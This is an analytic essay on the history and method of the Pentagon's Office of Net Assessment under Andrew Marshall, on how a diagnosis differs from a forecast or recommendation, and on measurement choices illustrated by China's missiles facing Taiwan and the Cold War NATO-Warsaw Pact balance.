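# Net assessment: diagnosing long-term competition without point forecasts, and its use for AI futures

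## The Pentagon office and the origin of net assessment

Net assessment is a way of comparing two or more rivals, usually states, over years or decades. The analyst weighs each side's strengths, weaknesses and likely responses together, then reports who is ahead in what, how that is changing, and why. American officials developed it during the Cold War to judge how the United States stood against the Soviet Union. Its home is the Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that works for the US Secretary of Defense. The Pentagon closed and then restored the office in 2025. Andrew Marshall, an economist by training, ran it from October 1973 until January 2015. According to Schutte (2015), whose biography *Casting Net Assessment* follows Marshall up to the office's founding, his former staff think of themselves as alumni of "St. Andrew's Prep".

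The office produces a diagnosis, which describes how things stand and which way they are moving, and explains why. It leaves the Secretary to decide what to do. This approach would appeal to anyone who has to judge a contest that may run for decades, such as the one between the United States and China over artificial intelligence, and who distrusts forecasts with dates attached. It is much less clear that a diagnosis avoids the hazards of prediction, and Marshall distinguished diagnosis from recommendation, not from prediction.

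### What "net" means

The word "net" is easiest to understand as a bookkeeping term. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) compares it with net profit, the figure that matters to a business after it subtracts its costs from its gross revenue. An analyst who counts only the rival's missiles and divisions has something like the gross figure. A net assessment covers the actions of both sides, which defence planners call Blue (their own) and Red (the rival). These actions include official plans and any bureaucratic habits that shape what a country will do.

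The comparison is inexact because revenue and costs are both in dollars, while tanks, training and doctrine have no common unit, so analysts cannot literally subtract one side from the other. Marshall had made much the same point in a 1966 paper for a convention of political scientists. He argued that adding up each country's forces evades the problem of estimating military power, because the totals do not show how one country's forces would deal with another's.

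Bracken argues that the US government did not look at both sides together because large organisations split big problems into pieces and give each piece to a department. After the Second World War the United States kept a strong standing military in peacetime for the first time in its history, and a large bureaucracy grew up around it. Civilian intelligence agencies studied Red while the armed services planned for Blue. Each guarded its own role and could justify withholding information because a leak might help the enemy. In Bracken's view, the staffs of the White House and the National Security Council (the president's forum for foreign and defence policy) were busy with the day-to-day coordination of the government and were not set up for the longer job of combining the two analyses, although many people assumed they were doing it.

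His example is the Soviet bomber force of the 1950s. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force, were estimating how hard the Soviet Union could strike the United States with nuclear weapons. The Soviet bombers, the Bison and the Bear, had such unreliable engines that few could have reached America without breaking down over the Arctic. Only a handful of people in the intelligence agencies knew this, and secrecy rules stopped them from telling RAND. So the RAND studies badly overstated Soviet striking power. Their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect the error and based their view of the risk to the United States on it.

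Bracken gives no source for the episode, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration of the mechanism than as settled history. The mechanism is plausible even without it. Everyone in the story did their job properly, but the combined picture was still wrong because nobody was responsible for putting the information together. The same secrecy could just as easily have hidden a Soviet strength.

### Earlier attempts

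The government had noticed the problem by 1952, when the director of central intelligence, Walter B. Smith, proposed evaluations of the Soviet Union that would combine national intelligence with data on America's own capabilities and intentions. He enclosed a sample paper on the Soviet Union's "net capability" to injure the continental United States.

On 19 January 1953, the day before Eisenhower succeeded Truman as president, the National Security Council set up a Special Evaluation Subcommittee to do this every year. Schutte is therefore right to credit Truman with it, while Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, credits Eisenhower. Eisenhower kept the group and made it permanent in 1955 as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, headed by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer.

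The committee studied only scenarios of a nuclear exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union, no more than about two years ahead. After the January 1956 report, Eisenhower wrote in his diary of an almost total economic collapse lasting at least six months, a federal government wiped out, and some 65 percent of the population needing medical care, which most of them would have no chance of getting. Marshall later judged that the reports had "considerable impact" on how top officials saw the nuclear balance, meaning the two sides' relative position in nuclear capability. But a two-year horizon and a single type of war left out most of the long rivalry, so the committee had little occasion to ask whether America's position was eroding over a decade, or why.

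Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense under Kennedy and Johnson, had the subcommittee abolished after its 1964 report. He thought that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the report was an inadequate basis for planning. Skypek finds the timing ironic because the Limited Test Ban Treaty, in force since October 1963, had made it much harder to monitor Soviet nuclear work by sampling the air, so American officials were relying more on extrapolation. Some comparative work resumed in the Pentagon's research and engineering directorate, where Fred Wikner's net technical assessment staff compared American and Soviet weapons and the science behind them. This work was technical rather than strategic, and no office was responsible for assessing how the two countries compared overall.

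### Marshall and the group of 1971

Marshall had been at RAND since 1949 and had spent much of the 1960s on that wider question. In 1963 he and his colleague Joseph Loftus reported that the Soviet armed forces had been shaped by decisions inside a bureaucracy with budgets and factions, rather than by the calculations of a few men at the top. Later in the decade he complained that American planners asked whether the arms race was stable but not how well the United States was doing in it. He also consulted for Wikner's staff.

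Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, brought Andrew Marshall to Washington in December 1969 to find out what was wrong with the intelligence reaching the White House. One thing Marshall found was that Nixon had stopped reading the CIA's daily brief. The next year, as background for a panel on arms-control options, Marshall wrote what he later considered his first national net assessment. His main conclusions were that the government lacked important data, such as on Soviet logistics and the readiness of Soviet units, and that it had no suitable methods for judging how the opposing forces would fare against each other in a given contingency. He recommended a proper study lasting 12 to 18 months.

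Instead, the National Security Council got a Net Assessment Group on its staff, partly through an accident of drafting. Nixon wanted to reform the intelligence agencies, and Marshall drafted the directive. As the draft circulated, somebody added, without Marshall's knowledge, a paragraph creating the group. Nixon issued the directive on 5 November 1971. Kissinger's aides then lobbied Marshall to lead the group, and he became a full-time official in April 1972.

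Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, saw the new group as another power grab by Kissinger. A blue-ribbon panel had urged Laird in 1970 to set up such a group under himself, but he had not acted. Within weeks, he created the post of director of net assessment in his own office and deliberately left it vacant, which blocked Kissinger. Several net assessment efforts started inside the Defense Department under Laird, but they yielded little. Marshall wrote in March 1973 that the one serving Laird directly "never really produced anything" and that those lower down had produced some good studies and some bad ones.

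### The memoranda and the four questions

Marshall used the delay to write down what net assessment should be. Its purpose, he wrote, was to give senior officials "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". He put the content into four questions:

1. Does the United States have a problem?
2. If so, how big is it?
3. Is it getting worse or better?
4. What are the underlying causes?

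None of them is about what to do. They are also broader than they look, because Marshall meant national security to include economic, political and technological matters. The comparison was to cover each side's doctrine, training, logistics and equipment design, as well as its weapons and forces, and how its purchasing habits affected costs and delays. Marshall warned that the first assessments would be "crude, tentative, and controversial", that the methods were undeveloped, and that the best resource available was "sustained hard intellectual effort".

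The date of this text is uncertain. Schutte quotes it from a memorandum for the record of 26 April 1972, while Skypek quotes the same sentences from a memorandum of 10 April 1973. Both dates may be right, because Marshall reused his own prose. The remark about intellectual effort reappears almost word for word in a memorandum that Schutte dates to 16 August 1972. In April 1973 Marshall was also chairing a committee assigned to define net assessment, which gave him good reason to recirculate the old text. Most likely, he framed the four questions in the spring of 1972 and circulated them again in 1973.

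Net assessment overlapped with two established kinds of analysis but differed from both. An intelligence threat assessment describes what a rival has and may intend. Marshall told Kissinger in May 1973 that net assessments would also cover American forces, programmes and policies. Net assessment differed more sharply from systems analysis, the quantitative method that McNamara's staff had made standard in the Pentagon. A systems analyst takes a defined job, such as destroying a set of targets, and looks for the cheapest way to do it. Marshall thought this led people to ask the wrong question, because any one purchase is only one move in a very long game against an opponent who also moves.

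He raised the subject again in an August 1973 letter to James Schlesinger, an old friend from RAND who had just become Secretary of Defense. He wrote that the standard methods dated from the 1950s, when the United States was "a rich man countering the activities of a poor man", and that it could no longer count on that advantage. The methods also dealt largely with fictional opponents. When analysts did not know how the Soviets would fight, they assumed that the Soviets had no difficulties, would behave as Americans would, or would use every weapon to best effect. Bracken's example of what this misses is that Soviet design bureaus with political clout or famous engineers got more than their share of the defence budget. An analyst who read a careful strategy into every new Soviet weapon was therefore often mistaking the result of bureaucratic rivalry for a plan.

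### Moorer's objection and the founding of the office

None of this got a study started. On 1 August 1972 Marshall's group proposed comparing how efficiently the American and Soviet military establishments worked. Laird objected to doing this in an interdepartmental group, and to doing it at all before anyone had a well-understood method. In October Kissinger noted in a margin that he would rather wait until after the presidential election. In a memorandum of 7 March 1973, kept in the file of Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), Marshall offered him five options, the last of which was to give up. Marshall preferred to agree informally with Elliot Richardson, Laird's successor, to begin with one small study. Another option was to have an interdepartmental committee define the method. Marshall called this option a ploy to get the other departments involved and wrote that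 such a committee was "not likely to produce much of value".

Kissinger chose the committee. On 29 March, in *National Security Study Memorandum 178* (1973), he asked the State Department, the Defense Department and the director of central intelligence to prepare, under Marshall's chairmanship, a paper on the process, its methods and its reporting procedures by 15 May. The ploy worked better than Marshall had expected. The committee agreed that the main role of net assessment should be diagnosis, and almost every senior official who commented was content to go ahead.

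The exception was Admiral Thomas Moorer, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a memorandum of 31 May 1973 he objected that the concept was still ill-defined, and that civilians should not be assessing military matters, which belonged to the Joint Chiefs. Marshall himself had admitted that the methods barely existed, and there was precedent for Moorer's second objection, since one of his predecessors had chaired the Net Evaluation Subcommittee. Skypek reports that Eliot Cohen, who worked in Marshall's office in the 1980s, later made the case for civilians. Cohen argued that officers change posts every two or three years, too fast for this kind of work, that civilians find it easier to see a question as a policymaker does, and that officers tend to regard themselves as apolitical technical experts and avoid awkward political questions. He also noticed that the services were reluctant to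 hand over assessments critical of their own readiness. This is a stronger argument against Moorer's position than the others, because half of a net assessment is a judgment on one's own forces, and the Joint Chiefs would have been assessing the services they led.

Nixon approved the programme despite Moorer's dissent. Kissinger announced the approval, along with a standing committee to oversee the work, in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* in June 1973. On 1 September, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) ordered the first study, which was to compare what it cost each country to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces, and to identify the trends and the areas of American advantage or disadvantage.

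By then the White House group was about to move. Schlesinger had taken over the Defense Department in July, in the reshuffle that followed Watergate, and he kept telephoning Marshall to persuade him to build an office there. Marshall hesitated because he and his wife planned to return to their house in Los Angeles. Schlesinger eventually settled the transfer with Kissinger, and on 18 October 1973 Marshall became director, a post Laird had created almost two years earlier but never filled. In late November the authority to commission net assessments also passed to the Secretary of Defense.

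## What a diagnosis claims that a forecast or a recommendation does not

When Marshall arrived at the Pentagon, there was agreement that he would produce a diagnosis, but little agreement on what it should contain. The same facts about a rival can go into a diagnosis, a forecast or a recommendation, and each can be wrong in a different way, so an assessor has to decide first which one to give.

### What Marshall ruled out

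Marshall asked for diagnosis rather than recommended actions. In a passage that Rhodes, a former director of RAND Australia, quotes, he also wrote that net assessment would show how efficiently each side did things and where it had a comparative advantage, but that it was "not intended to provide recommendation as to force levels or force structures", meaning the numbers and mix of ships, aircraft and divisions that a country keeps. Marshall did not mention prediction in either statement.

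The method looked forward from the start. One of Marshall's four questions was whether the problem was getting worse or better. His May 1973 committee report based the method on comparison, diagnostics and trend analysis, and Skypek describes analysts extrapolating long-term trends into scenarios 20 to 25 years ahead. Walter (2022), in *Assessing "Reflections on Net Assessment" by Andrew W. Marshall*, quotes the Pentagon's 2020 directive for the office, which calls for assessments of the "future prospects" of American military capabilities against those of other countries. Gideon Akavia explains in the Hebrew review *How to Form a Long-Term Strategy* that Marshall's office had to spot problems and opportunities early enough for the Secretary of Defense to act on them. That seems hard to do without saying something about the future.

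*Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile National Interest review of a biography by two of Marshall's protégés, refers to his admission that net assessment could provide neither clear predictions nor concrete advice. This is a paraphrase, and it describes a limit of the method rather than a rule against predicting. The review also quotes Marshall's 1972 statement that the United States "is now, and will continue to be" in a strategic arms competition with the Soviet Union, one that planners should treat as endless. The words "will continue to be" are a forecast, although they give no probability or end date. According to the review, the biographers also rank predicting China's rise as a rival among Marshall's most important contributions.

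Anyone who says that a "diagnostic" office also would not make predictions is therefore adding their own claim, and Marshall's practice is evidence against it.

### The four parts of a diagnosis

A full diagnosis of a competition makes four claims:

1. **Position:** where the rivals now stand relative to each other.
2. **Direction and rate:** which way that position has been moving, and how fast.
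3. **Cause:** what is moving it.
4. **Consequence:** what would follow if the cause persists.

The first three roughly match Marshall's questions. The fourth is closer to a question Bracken recommends asking habitually: "Where will current trends in my organization lead if nothing is done?" He is concerned with small decisions that each look reasonable at the time but add up, over years, to an untenable position. The question works just as well for a rival. Any answer is a conditional forecast, one that holds only if a stated condition is met. Such forecasts seem to be a normal part of net assessment. USAID cites a 1990 Institute for Defense Analyses report for the claim that net assessments help planners with "what if" questions about broad courses of action.

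The other three claims are about the present and the past, but they can still be wrong. Bracken's example is the journalist John Gunther, who interviewed leaders in six countries in the summer of 1941 and wrote that October that everyone knew Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Within months the war showed that Britain was a distant third, behind the United States and Japan. Gunther's claim was not a forecast that failed but a description that was already wrong when he wrote it, because beliefs about British power lagged behind the facts.

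The second claim also implies more than it states. A rate of change describes only the years an analyst has measured, but an official who reads that the balance "is getting worse" will assume it will keep getting worse for a while, and the analyst usually wants the official to assume this.

### An example: the missiles facing Taiwan

Bracken wrote in 2006 that China had over 800 missiles facing Taiwan, up from almost none twenty years earlier. He used the figures to show why the length of the period studied matters. China's forces changed little from one year to the next, so an analyst who asked only whether Beijing would decide to attack could miss a very large shift.

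He did not say what caused the build-up or how well Taiwan could defend itself. The four statements below supply those details for illustration, as an analyst might have written them in 2006.

- **Diagnosis:** "China can fire far more missiles at Taiwan's airfields than Taiwan can intercept. Twenty years ago it could not. It has added about 40 missiles a year on average, and Taiwan's defences have grown more slowly. The main cause is that a missile costs China much less than it costs Taiwan to stop one. As long as that is true, Taiwan's position will keep getting worse."
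- **Point forecast:** "In 2016 China will have 1,200 missiles facing Taiwan."
- **Conditional forecast:** "If missiles stay cheaper than interceptors, and Beijing and Taipei reach no political settlement, China will have more missiles facing Taiwan in 2016 than it has now."
- **Recommendation:** "The United States should help Taiwan to harden its runways and disperse its aircraft instead of selling it more interceptors."

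| Statement | What its author commits to | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Separate claims about position, trend, cause and consequence | Evidence that Taiwan could stop most of the missiles, or that China was building them for another reason; later, a recovery in Taiwan's position although the costs had not changed |
| Point forecast | One number on one date | A count in 2016 well away from 1,200 |
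| Conditional forecast | An increase, provided that both conditions hold | No increase although both conditions held; if either condition failed, the forecast remains untested |
| Recommendation | A goal, and a judgment that this is the best available way to reach it | A better use of the same money, or a good reason to give up the goal |

The figure of 1,200 comes from adding 40 missiles a year for ten more years to the existing 800. But Bracken's two figures also fit other paths. If China had built nearly all of the missiles in the second decade, the recent rate would be about 80 a year and the forecast 1,600. If it had started with 50 missiles and the force had grown by a constant percentage each year, it would have quadrupled every ten years, and the forecast would be 3,200. Giving a single number requires picking one of these paths, but the diagnosis doesn't depend on which is right,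 because Taiwan's position gets worse on all three.

But we can learn very little from the number alone. Whether 1,200 missiles would be a disaster for Taiwan depends on its shelters, spare runways and interceptors. The same problem came up in the Cold War. In CIA's *What Role Should Intelligence Play in US-Soviet Net Assessments?* (1977), an official remarks that projections of Soviet forces "tend to be sterile" unless the reader also learns how the trends would affect Soviet capabilities against the United States.

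The claim about cause is the riskiest and most useful part of the diagnosis. China's leaders might have built the missiles to deter Taiwan from declaring independence, in which case a political settlement should slow the programme. The cause might also be bureaucratic. Bracken thought that infantry generals were losing influence in China and several other countries, while civilian defence scientists were gaining it. If that drove the build-up, it might well continue after a settlement, or after Taiwan had found a cheap defence. Three analysts could agree on every figure and still expect different things because they disagreed about the cause. A forecaster who only extended the trend would avoid this risk, and could be right about 2016 without understanding the programme.

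The recommendation needs information that the other statements don't contain, such as how much the United States cares about Taiwan and what else it could do with the money. Two officials could accept the whole diagnosis and still disagree about whether to arm Taiwan or stay out of the dispute.

### Whether an explanation is a prediction in disguise

Some philosophers have held that anyone who can explain an event could also have predicted it. If they are right, an analyst who gives the cause of a trend is making a forecast, whether or not he means to.

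Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out this thesis in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948). In their view, to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws together with conditions that held beforehand. If L stands for a law, C for a condition and E for the event, every explanation has this form:

L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ
C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ
Therefore, E

Hempel and Oppenheim give the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops for a moment before it rises, because the heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury sinks to fill the extra space. Then the mercury warms too, and it expands much more than the glass. Someone who knew the laws of heat and the state of the thermometer could have predicted the drop. For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction therefore have the same structure and differ only in the starting point. A person explaining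 an event already knows it happened and looks for the premises, while a person predicting it has the premises and derives the event before it happens. They concluded that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises would have allowed someone to predict the event.

By this standard, nobody has fully explained the missile build-up, because there are no laws from which an analyst in 1986 could have deduced a force of over 800 missiles in 2006. Hempel used the term "explanation sketch" for the accounts historians usually give, which indicate the relevant laws and conditions without stating them in full. The causal part of a net assessment is also an explanation sketch. So even if Hempel and Oppenheim are right, it is not a disguised forecast, but only because the explanation is too incomplete to produce one.

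Michael Scriven rejected the thesis itself. In *Explanation and Prediction in Evolutionary Theory* (1959), he argued that biologists can explain why a species survived or died out even when the outcome depended on changes in its surroundings that nobody could have predicted. His best-known counterexample is paresis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a small minority of them. A doctor can explain a patient's paresis by pointing to the syphilis, but the sensible prediction beforehand would have been that the patient would not get paresis.

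Hempel replied in 1965 that syphilis alone does not adequately explain paresis. Paresis so rarely follows syphilis that having syphilis cannot explain why this patient developed it when most others did not. He was much less sure of the converse, that every good prediction could serve as an explanation. A doctor who sees small white spots inside a child's cheeks can predict measles, but it is doubtful that the spots explain the illness.

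Scriven's example seems to show that people can usefully explain things they could not have predicted. But their explanations still commit them to some predictions. A doctor who blames syphilis for paresis must also accept that a patient who never catches syphilis will not get paresis. Similarly, an analyst who says that cheap missiles are the main cause of Taiwan's decline must expect that the decline would slow if interception became much cheaper. An analyst who claims only that cost is one cause among several makes a weaker commitment, since the other causes might keep the build-up going.

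A causal diagnosis therefore entails conditional forecasts but no unconditional ones. To turn it into an unconditional forecast, the analyst only has to add an estimate of how likely the cause is to last. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Taiwan's position will be worse in ten years if the cause persists, and an 80 percent chance that the cause will persist. The overall chance of a worse position is then at least 72 percent (0.9 × 0.8). It is at most 92 percent, which assumes the position is certain to get worse even without the cause. A Secretary of Defense will probably ask whether the cause will last, and an analyst who has studied it for years should have an opinion.

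An analyst also has some reason to volunteer a prediction. Picking a cause after seeing twenty years of data means fitting the explanation to known facts, which philosophers call accommodation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), predictivists hold that evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory accommodated it. Philosophers still dispute this, but if predictivists are right, an analyst who never says what should happen next gives up the chance to get stronger evidence for the diagnosis.

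### Diagnosis and prognosis in medicine

Doctors distinguish a diagnosis, which identifies a patient's illness, from a prognosis, which is a judgment of how the illness will probably develop. A child with type 1 diabetes, whose body has stopped making insulin, would have had the same diagnosis in 1920 as in 1930. In 1920 the child would usually have died within a year or two. After doctors first treated a patient with insulin in 1922, such a child could live for decades with treatment, though the outlook without it was as bad as before. A careful doctor therefore gives one prognosis with insulin and another without it.

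Only the claims about position and cause are clearly diagnosis in the medical sense. The claim about direction resembles the history of the illness, and the claim about what follows if the cause persists is the prognosis for an untreated patient. Marshall's "diagnosis" therefore covers more than a doctor's, so it is misleading to cite the medical term as proof that net assessment makes no predictions.

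The comparison with a doctor also overstates what an assessor can know. A doctor's prognosis rests on what happened to thousands of patients with the same illness, but there was only one rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. An illness may change in response to treatment, but it cannot learn what the doctor thinks and plan accordingly, as a rival can. The CIA memorandum treats such planning as a limit on long-range work. In it, the official tells the agency's new director that an assessment of how much damage the two superpowers could do to each other in a nuclear war ten years later would be "highly dependent on what each side does in the intervening years". The agency was more willing to look ahead for other pairs of countries, such as India and Pakistan or Greece and Turkey, and had sometimes forecast their military balances as much as five years ahead.

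Marshall's role was more like that of a pathologist than that of most doctors, who treat the illnesses they diagnose. A pathologist examines a tissue sample and reports the findings to the doctor in charge of the patient.

### Why Marshall kept out of force planning

Rhodes was writing after an Australian government review recommended basing defence planning on net assessment, which he thought would be a mistake. A net assessment combines figures with a great deal of expert judgment, so someone who wants a particular submarine or missile can bias it without falsifying any numbers. According to Rhodes, Marshall worried that a link to force planning would bias or corrupt the analysis in this way. The passage Rhodes quotes from Marshall contains the rule but not the reason, so the reason is Rhodes's account of Marshall's thinking. It is plausible because the armed services compete for money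 and would have had every incentive to lobby an office whose reports decided who got it.

Marshall's staff stayed out of that competition. Akavia reports that they did not help draw up current work plans or divide the budget among the services, and that Marshall thought officers in the services should propose the solutions. Staying out probably also protected the office's independence. Under the directive Walter quotes, the office may send its assessments to the Secretary without the approval of any other Pentagon official. The services would have found that privilege much harder to tolerate if the office had used it to tell the Secretary which of their programmes to cut.

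The CIA had a similar worry about its own standing. Its analysts mostly avoided examining alternative American options because, in the words of the 1977 memorandum, "that would have intruded us into the policymaking field". The official who wrote it saw an advantage in having the agency run net assessments, because many readers would trust professionals with no stake in the policy. The drawback was that other readers would distrust them, and this distrust could spread to the agency's ordinary intelligence work.

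Even if everyone involved were honest, there would be another reason to separate recommendations from the assessment, which is that a recommendation requires values and information the assessment does not contain, as the Taiwan example showed. The designers of the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment came to much the same conclusion around 1970. In Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, someone who wrote a monograph on the office explains that it focused on informing the debate and made no policy recommendations after its first assessment, because these would have required information from outside the assessment.

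Bracken agrees that choosing a strategy is the policymaker's job, but he draws the line less strictly than Marshall. He thinks net assessment can still define what any good strategy should have, such as parts that work together and attention to people and organisations as well as technology. Such advice is too general for a Secretary to use in deciding what to buy, but an assessor can use it to criticise a strategy without proposing another.

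### Who chooses the problem

An office can keep recommendations out of its reports and still influence policy through its choice of subjects. A Secretary who receives a long study of Soviet missiles and nothing on arms control will spend more time thinking about missiles. Marshall understood this. On the day Kissinger asked for the 1973 committee paper, Marshall warned in a memorandum, now in Kissinger's file, against negotiating a definitive list of the first assessments with other departments, because it would "foreclose" Kissinger's options.

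Net assessors also say that much of their skill lies in choosing the subject. Bracken thinks that finding an important problem that others have overlooked often matters more than the tools for analysing it. He recalls a Pentagon briefing in the 1970s at which the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn announced that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on ending a nuclear war. When an official challenged him, Kahn answered that he had assigned two junior people to the subject for a couple of days the week before, which was more thought than the whole Defense Department had given it. Similarly, Walter quotes Marshall as saying that mediocre answers to good questions are worth more than splendid answers to poor ones. But deciding which questions are good involves a judgment about what the government ought to care about.

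Wording can also steer the reader. Bracken describes America's loss of interest in nuclear weapons after the Cold War as "forgetting", and contrasts it with the "learning" in China, India and other countries. He may be right about the facts, but hardly anyone thinks forgetting is a good idea, so the word already suggests a remedy. An analyst who favoured disarmament might call the same change restraint.

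Skypek writes that net assessors treat relations between states as inherently competitive rather than inherently cooperative, an assumption that lies deeper than an assessment's subject or wording. An analyst who starts from it will look for advantages over the rival and may never ask whether an agreement would leave both sides better off. The National Interest's review charges that Marshall himself had a "clear and consistent policy agenda", which was to prepare the United States for a long rivalry in which it should be ready to use force to win. Its evidence comes largely from his years at RAND and his support for nuclear forces that could destroy Soviet weapons before they were launched. That evidence shows that Marshall had strong views on policy, but not that he wrote them into the Pentagon office's assessments, most of which remain secret.

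The objection is valid, but it would apply to any adviser, since nobody can study everything. When the assessor withholds recommendations, the Secretary is still free to accept a diagnosis and reject the remedy it seems to suggest. But withholding recommendations cannot alert the Secretary to a problem the assessor never chose to study. That requires giving someone other than the assessor a say in which subjects are studied. In 1973, Marshall resisted giving another department such a say.

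## Choosing what to compare and how to measure it

After picking a subject, such as the Soviet threat to Western Europe, an assessor still has to decide which countries belong on each side, whether to study a region or a kind of capability, how many years to cover, what it would mean to be ahead, and which figures to collect. These decisions can matter more than the data. In 1988, experts working from much the same figures disagreed about whether the Soviet bloc heavily outnumbered NATO in Central Europe or roughly equalled it. Estimates of the share of Soviet output spent on defence have ranged from about 6 to 30 percent.

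### Power against whom

Marshall (1966), in *Problems of Estimating Military Power*, argued that a country's military power can be estimated only relative to another country or alliance. When people said that American forces were more powerful than in 1960, Marshall replied that the claim's meaning was unclear because other countries' forces had grown too. A count of forces also leaves out distance, bases and supply, which affect how a war between two countries would turn out.

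He even doubted that military power is transitive, meaning that if A is more powerful than B, and B than C, then A must be more powerful than C. One can imagine an island whose navy could blockade a trading state into surrender, while the trading state's army could overrun a landlocked neighbour. But the neighbour grows its own food, so it has little to fear from the island. If power works like this, a ranking of the world's armed forces from first to last has no clear meaning.

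Marshall's historical example was the German attack on France in 1940. France signed an armistice six weeks after the attack began, even though the two sides' roughly equal forces and equipment might have suggested a stalemate like that of the First World War. Skypek notes that the Allies were stronger overall but weaker in some sectors, including the one where the main German breakthrough came. He attributes much of the German success to doctrine, the army's ideas about how to use its forces.

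An analyst who had counted every tank correctly in April 1940 would still have missed the danger. Counting by sector would have helped only if the analyst had also guessed where the Germans would attack, and the Allied commanders expected the main blow further north. Numbers still have some use because, according to Skypek, states with larger forces have won most of their wars against those with smaller ones.

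### The choices in order

Choosing which rivals to compare is simple for two countries but not for alliances. Marshall warned against adding up the forces of allies, because those forces differ in training and support, do not combine easily, and serve governments with different interests. He thought that predicting how alliances would behave in war raised questions "far beyond our capabilities to answer". An assessor still has to assume some answer, because even leaving an ally out of the count assumes that it will contribute nothing.

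A net assessment can compare rivals by region or by function. A regional assessment covers everything the rivals could use in one place, such as Northeast Asia. A functional assessment covers one kind of capability, such as naval or nuclear forces, wherever it is. Regional assessments account better for geography, but they can miss that a country could bring in forces from elsewhere or might need to send some away.

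Marshall described a regional measure he found especially interesting. The analyst draws a line on a map through the furthest points at which a country could keep a given number of units supplied over the existing transport network, does the same for its rival, and looks for the places where the two could support equal forces. For the United States and China, those places were rather far into the Asian continent, even in difficult areas such as India's northern border. This contradicted a common view that China would have the advantage there, and analysts could not have found it by counting soldiers.

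**Time span**

Most of a military budget goes on programmes that a government has already approved, so only a small part can change the direction of the forces in any one year. This makes the near future fairly easy to estimate. In a 1966 paper, Marshall thought that looking more than about four or five years ahead required an understanding of how military organisations make decisions, which nobody had. His office later used scenarios set 20 to 25 years ahead. This is consistent with his earlier view if analysts use the scenarios to test a judgment, but the 1966 paper is a good reason not to treat them as forecasts.

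How far back an analyst looks also matters. Under Stalin, Soviet military journals published few new ideas, yet the Soviet Union started its atomic weapons and missile programmes and began to emphasise air defence. After his death in 1953, the journals filled with debate about strategy, but the forces changed very little. An analyst who relied on the journals and studied only the mid-1950s would have mistaken those years for the revolutionary period.

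Planners often assume that equal forces are enough and that an advantage means having more of whatever the rival has, a habit Marshall called the "symmetry syndrome". When an opponent bought bombers, the United States tended to buy more bombers rather than more air defences. Marshall suspected that matching the opponent spared military leaders some very uncertain calculations and left them free to protect their organisations from peacetime budget cuts.

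The habit also affected arms control. At a 1958 conference on surprise attack, Western delegates wanted to monitor missiles and long-range bombers, while the Soviets wanted to monitor ground forces in Central Europe. Each side tried to convince the other that it had misunderstood modern war. Marshall thought the West could have offered to let the Soviets monitor Western ground forces in exchange for monitoring Soviet missiles. No one proposed this, apparently because everyone assumed an agreement had to treat both sides identically.

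An assessor can sensibly decide what to count only after making the other choices. A measure is useful if it tends to rise when the advantage does. Manpower, industrial capacity and numbers of weapons are inputs to military power. Marshall complained that analysts had standard ways of describing these inputs but no standard way of estimating what would happen when the forces met.

### NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Central Europe

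For most of the Cold War, Western governments believed that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with its East European satellites, had stronger conventional forces than NATO. This belief was the main reason NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Pact invaded. James Thomson, a RAND analyst, had worked on the question since joining the Secretary of Defense's staff in 1974. In *An Unfavorable Situation* (1988), he tried to summarize the evidence and concluded that NATO would probably lose most of the wars he considered.

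Thomson was unusually open about his choices. He studied West Germany and left out NATO's northern and southern flanks. He assumed that the Warsaw Pact would respect Austria's neutrality, so NATO had to defend a front of about 650 to 750 km instead of as much as 900 km. He defined success as holding West German territory without using nuclear weapons. NATO would have looked better under a lower standard, such as holding out only until its leaders could decide whether to use those weapons.

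The table shows how much the ratio depends on the measure. The tank and manpower ratios are Thomson's, and the others follow from his figures.

| Measure | NATO | Warsaw Pact | Pact advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisions in Central Europe | 34 | 57 | 1.7:1 |
| The same forces, weighted for quality | 27 | 40 | 1.5:1 |
| Tanks | not given | not given | 2.14:1 |
| Active-duty manpower | not given | not given | 1.2:1 |
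| Combat aircraft in Central Europe | 1,300 | 3,300 | 2.5:1 |
| Combat aircraft including reinforcements | 3,300 | 4,000 | 1.2:1 |

Politicians could argue truthfully for a bigger defence budget by citing the tank figures, or against one by citing the manpower figures.

Counting divisions is a poor way to compare forces because divisions vary in size and weapons. Thomson counted a separate brigade as a third of a division and noted that French divisions were far smaller than American or German ones. In the early 1970s the Pentagon began using a scoring system to correct for such differences. Analysts scored each type of weapon for firepower, mobility and survivability, weighted the categories by importance, and added up the scores for each unit. They then divided the total by the score of an American armoured division to get the number of "equivalent divisions". The weighting reduced NATO's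 total by about a fifth and the Pact's by almost a third, so NATO's divisions were better armed on average.

The scores depended on military judgment as well as physical data, and they did not account for how weapons work together. Infantry with good artillery behind it is worth more than the same infantry alone, but the system gave both the same score. Thomson used the system because he knew of nothing better.

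Whichever count is used, the analyst must still decide which countries to include. Of the Pact's 57 divisions, 31 were East European. Without them, NATO would have had 34 divisions against 26 Soviet ones. The Soviet Union had invaded Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and had come close to invading Poland in 1980–81, so its allies' loyalty was uncertain. Thomson counted all the East European divisions because he expected that Soviet leaders would not attack if they doubted their allies. He also assumed that every NATO member would fight, including France, which had left the alliance's command structure in the 1960s. He argued that analysts could hardly begin an assessment meant to guide NATO's policy by naming the allies they expected to desert.

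That is reasonable for deciding what NATO should prepare for, but less so for describing the balance, because the doubts that might have kept the Soviets from attacking were part of NATO's real position.

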